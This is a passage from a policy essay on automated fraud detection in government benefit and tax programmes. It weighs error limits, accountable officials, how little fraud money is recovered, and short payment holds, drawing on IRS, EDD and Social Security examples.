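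The agency also needs to decide in advance what share of penalties can be wrong before it stops using the system. If a wrongful penalty is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the limit is 20%. Auditors could re-examine 100 randomly chosen penalties each month, and the agency could continue only if 13 or fewer were wrong. A system in which 20% of penalties are wrong would then pass about one month in 20. If the agency allowed 20 wrong cases, the same system would pass more than half the time. The limit can be higher for a letter or a brief hold, so the IRS can defend filters even though about half of the returns they select are legitimate.

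Somebody has to apply the rule even when stopping the system is embarrassing or expensive. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of its scheme, and the California State Auditor criticised EDD for being slow to accept responsibility for the frozen accounts. Naming one person who can halt the system costs almost nothing. The only evidence for doing so comes from schemes that failed without such a person, so it is unclear how much difference one would make.

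That person should also have to approve the system again whenever a check or data source changes. In 2024, the IRS stopped exempting a group of taxpayers from some of its filters because fraud in that group was rising. Selections from the group increased from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%, so the number of legitimate returns selected rose from about 17,000 to 131,000. About 62% of the additional selections were legitimate. The change may still have been right, since it also caught more fraud, but the earlier approval should not cover a system that selects so many more legitimate returns.

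Changes can also cost the public money. EDD accidentally removed a safeguard for four months and, before it noticed, paid $1 billion to claimants whose identities were in doubt. Requiring approval for every change would slow urgent repairs, so the official needs to be able to approve a temporary change within a day and review it afterwards.

### The cost of waiting

Defenders of immediate action argue that stolen money is rarely recovered, and the pandemic provides strong evidence for this. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of everything paid. By May 2023, states had reported recovering $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1% of that estimate.

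States did only slightly better at recovering money when they had formally established fraud. By September 2022, they had recovered $145.3 million of the $3.6 billion in established fraud across three pandemic programmes, or 4%, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and State Workforce Agencies Need to Do More to Recover Pandemic* (2025). Money lost to identity theft was especially hard to recover because investigators first had to find out who had taken it.

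Current figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Boston 25 News reported that Massachusetts auditors identified $10.6 million in benefit fraud over six months, of which the state has recovered $285,339, or 2.7%. The state replied that this figure excludes recoveries by other agencies, and that federal law prevents it from reclaiming Medicaid benefits from individual members. The critic who called for stronger checks before payment works for a company that supplies them to governments.

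Delaying action against suspected fraud can also hurt innocent people. If a thief's tax return gets through, the real taxpayer has to prove that she didn't file it, and the IRS currently takes about 18 months to resolve such a case. By holding refunds first, the IRS stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024 and 2025, about $21,000 for each confirmed theft.

The argument for immediate suspension is strongest for a large single payment, because the thief needs to succeed only once. With a monthly benefit, a month's notice costs one payment per fraudulent claim. In the example, notice would let 9,000 fraudulent claims collect one more payment each, while immediate suspension would interrupt payments to 19,800 innocent people. Even if the fraudsters repay nothing and every innocent person eventually gets her money, notice is the better choice when a month's delay harms each innocent person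 by at least about 45% of the payment's value. That much harm is plausible for someone who needs the money for rent, but less so for a taxpayer who planned to save her refund.

The agency can also recover more from people it can identify. The ten states that the inspector general's auditors examined closely recovered 30% of non-fraudulent overpayments in the programme for self-employed workers, but only 4% of fraudulent ones. When a claimant's identity is known, a doubtful wage record is therefore a weak reason to stop payment before checking, because the agency can deduct any overpayment from her later benefits.

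Savings figures can make immediate action look better than it is. MeriTalk reports that CMS claimed $41.9 billion in Medicare savings for fiscal year 2025, and that 68% of this was money it had avoided paying, partly through automatic denials. Stopping improper payments in advance avoids having to recover the money later, but a wrongly refused claim that nobody contests can also look like a saving.

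Sometimes an agency can make fraud less profitable without accusing anyone. The programme for self-employed workers let new claimants collect several thousand dollars at once for past weeks. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, fraudulent claims fell sharply after EDD stopped paying this money automatically. EDD took other steps at about the same time, so the fall may have had several causes. Honest workers who were owed money for past weeks probably had to wait longer for it.

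### Short holds on risky payments

If the main danger is a thief who disappears with the money, an agency could hold only the payments a thief is most likely to request, such as the first payment to a new account or a payment to changed bank details. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, has tried both kinds of hold.

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration began holding new claims made by telephone for three days to run a fraud check. Among more than 110,000 claims, the check found two with a high probability of fraud, while retirement claims took 25% longer to process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). The agency dropped the hold the next month. Testing the check without holding claims would have revealed the low rate of fraud and delayed no one. New claims were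 much riskier in the pandemic programme, which at first let people certify their own eligibility, so holding every new account makes sense only where fraud among new accounts is common.

The evidence for checks on changed bank details is better but still incomplete. In four weeks, the agency's security checks stopped telephone requests involving more than 20,000 Social Security numbers. The agency estimated that its tools had saved $19.9 million. Up to 72% of those flagged did not try again, which the agency took as a strong sign of fraud, but Nextgov/FCW pointed out that some of them may have been legitimate callers who gave up. At least 28% did try again, so the checks probably stopped thousands of legitimate requests.

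A hold on a change of bank details does less harm than a hold on the benefit itself, because the agency can keep paying the old account and ask its owner whether she requested the change. This doesn't help if she has closed that account. Better proof of identity can also shorten the hold. The Social Security Administration (2025) cut the wait for online changes from 30 days to one business day when it introduced stricter identity checks. Anyone who changes bank details by phone now needs a one-time PIN from her online account or has to prove her identity in person, according to PolicyRisk's *SSA Bans Phone Changes for Secure Benefit Updates*. People without internet access therefore have to visit an office.

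Agencies can also target holds by using specific warning signs. The US Labor Department's inspector general found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic payments by looking for claimants who had filed in several states, were dead, were in federal prison or had suspicious email addresses, according to Straight Arrow News' *$45.6 billion in COVID-19 unemployment payments identified potentially fraudulent*. California did not compare all its claims with prison records and paid about $810 million to 45,000 claimants in prison. Warning signs can point to the wrong person, so claimants need a quick way to clear themselves.

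The hold should also expire after a few days, with the agency paying if it has found no further evidence of fraud. Without a deadline, a hold becomes a refusal for everyone who misses the letter or can't get through on the phone. A thief could wait for the hold to end, so the hold works only if the agency checks the claim before then.

### When is it defensible to act first?

An organisation can defend acting before human review if a mistake does the affected person little harm and they can reverse it quickly. The organisation also needs direct evidence of the problem, or a way to get it almost immediately, and must routinely measure its errors. All these conditions are necessary because a small harm becomes large if reversing it takes months, and a quick reversal helps only people who know about the mistake. Without measurement, nobody can tell whether the harm is small and brief.

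A blocked card payment usually passes this test. The customer can usually reverse the decision within minutes, and her answer gives the bank direct evidence that its fraud score doesn't provide. To measure its errors, the bank also needs to follow up some of the payments that nobody confirmed. A block can fail the test if the bank freezes her only card while she is abroad and nobody answers the phone. She then needs someone who can release the money at once.

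A person should review a fraud debt before the agency issues it. In Michigan, some people needed years to get heavy penalties reversed. An agency can't establish by text message whether a claimant lied, and it can't tell from appeals alone how many of its debts are wrong. Because the benefit has already been paid, issuing the debt a month later loses little money. The agency therefore has time to obtain the actual pay records, ask the claimant for her explanation and have someone assess both before it accuses her of fraud.
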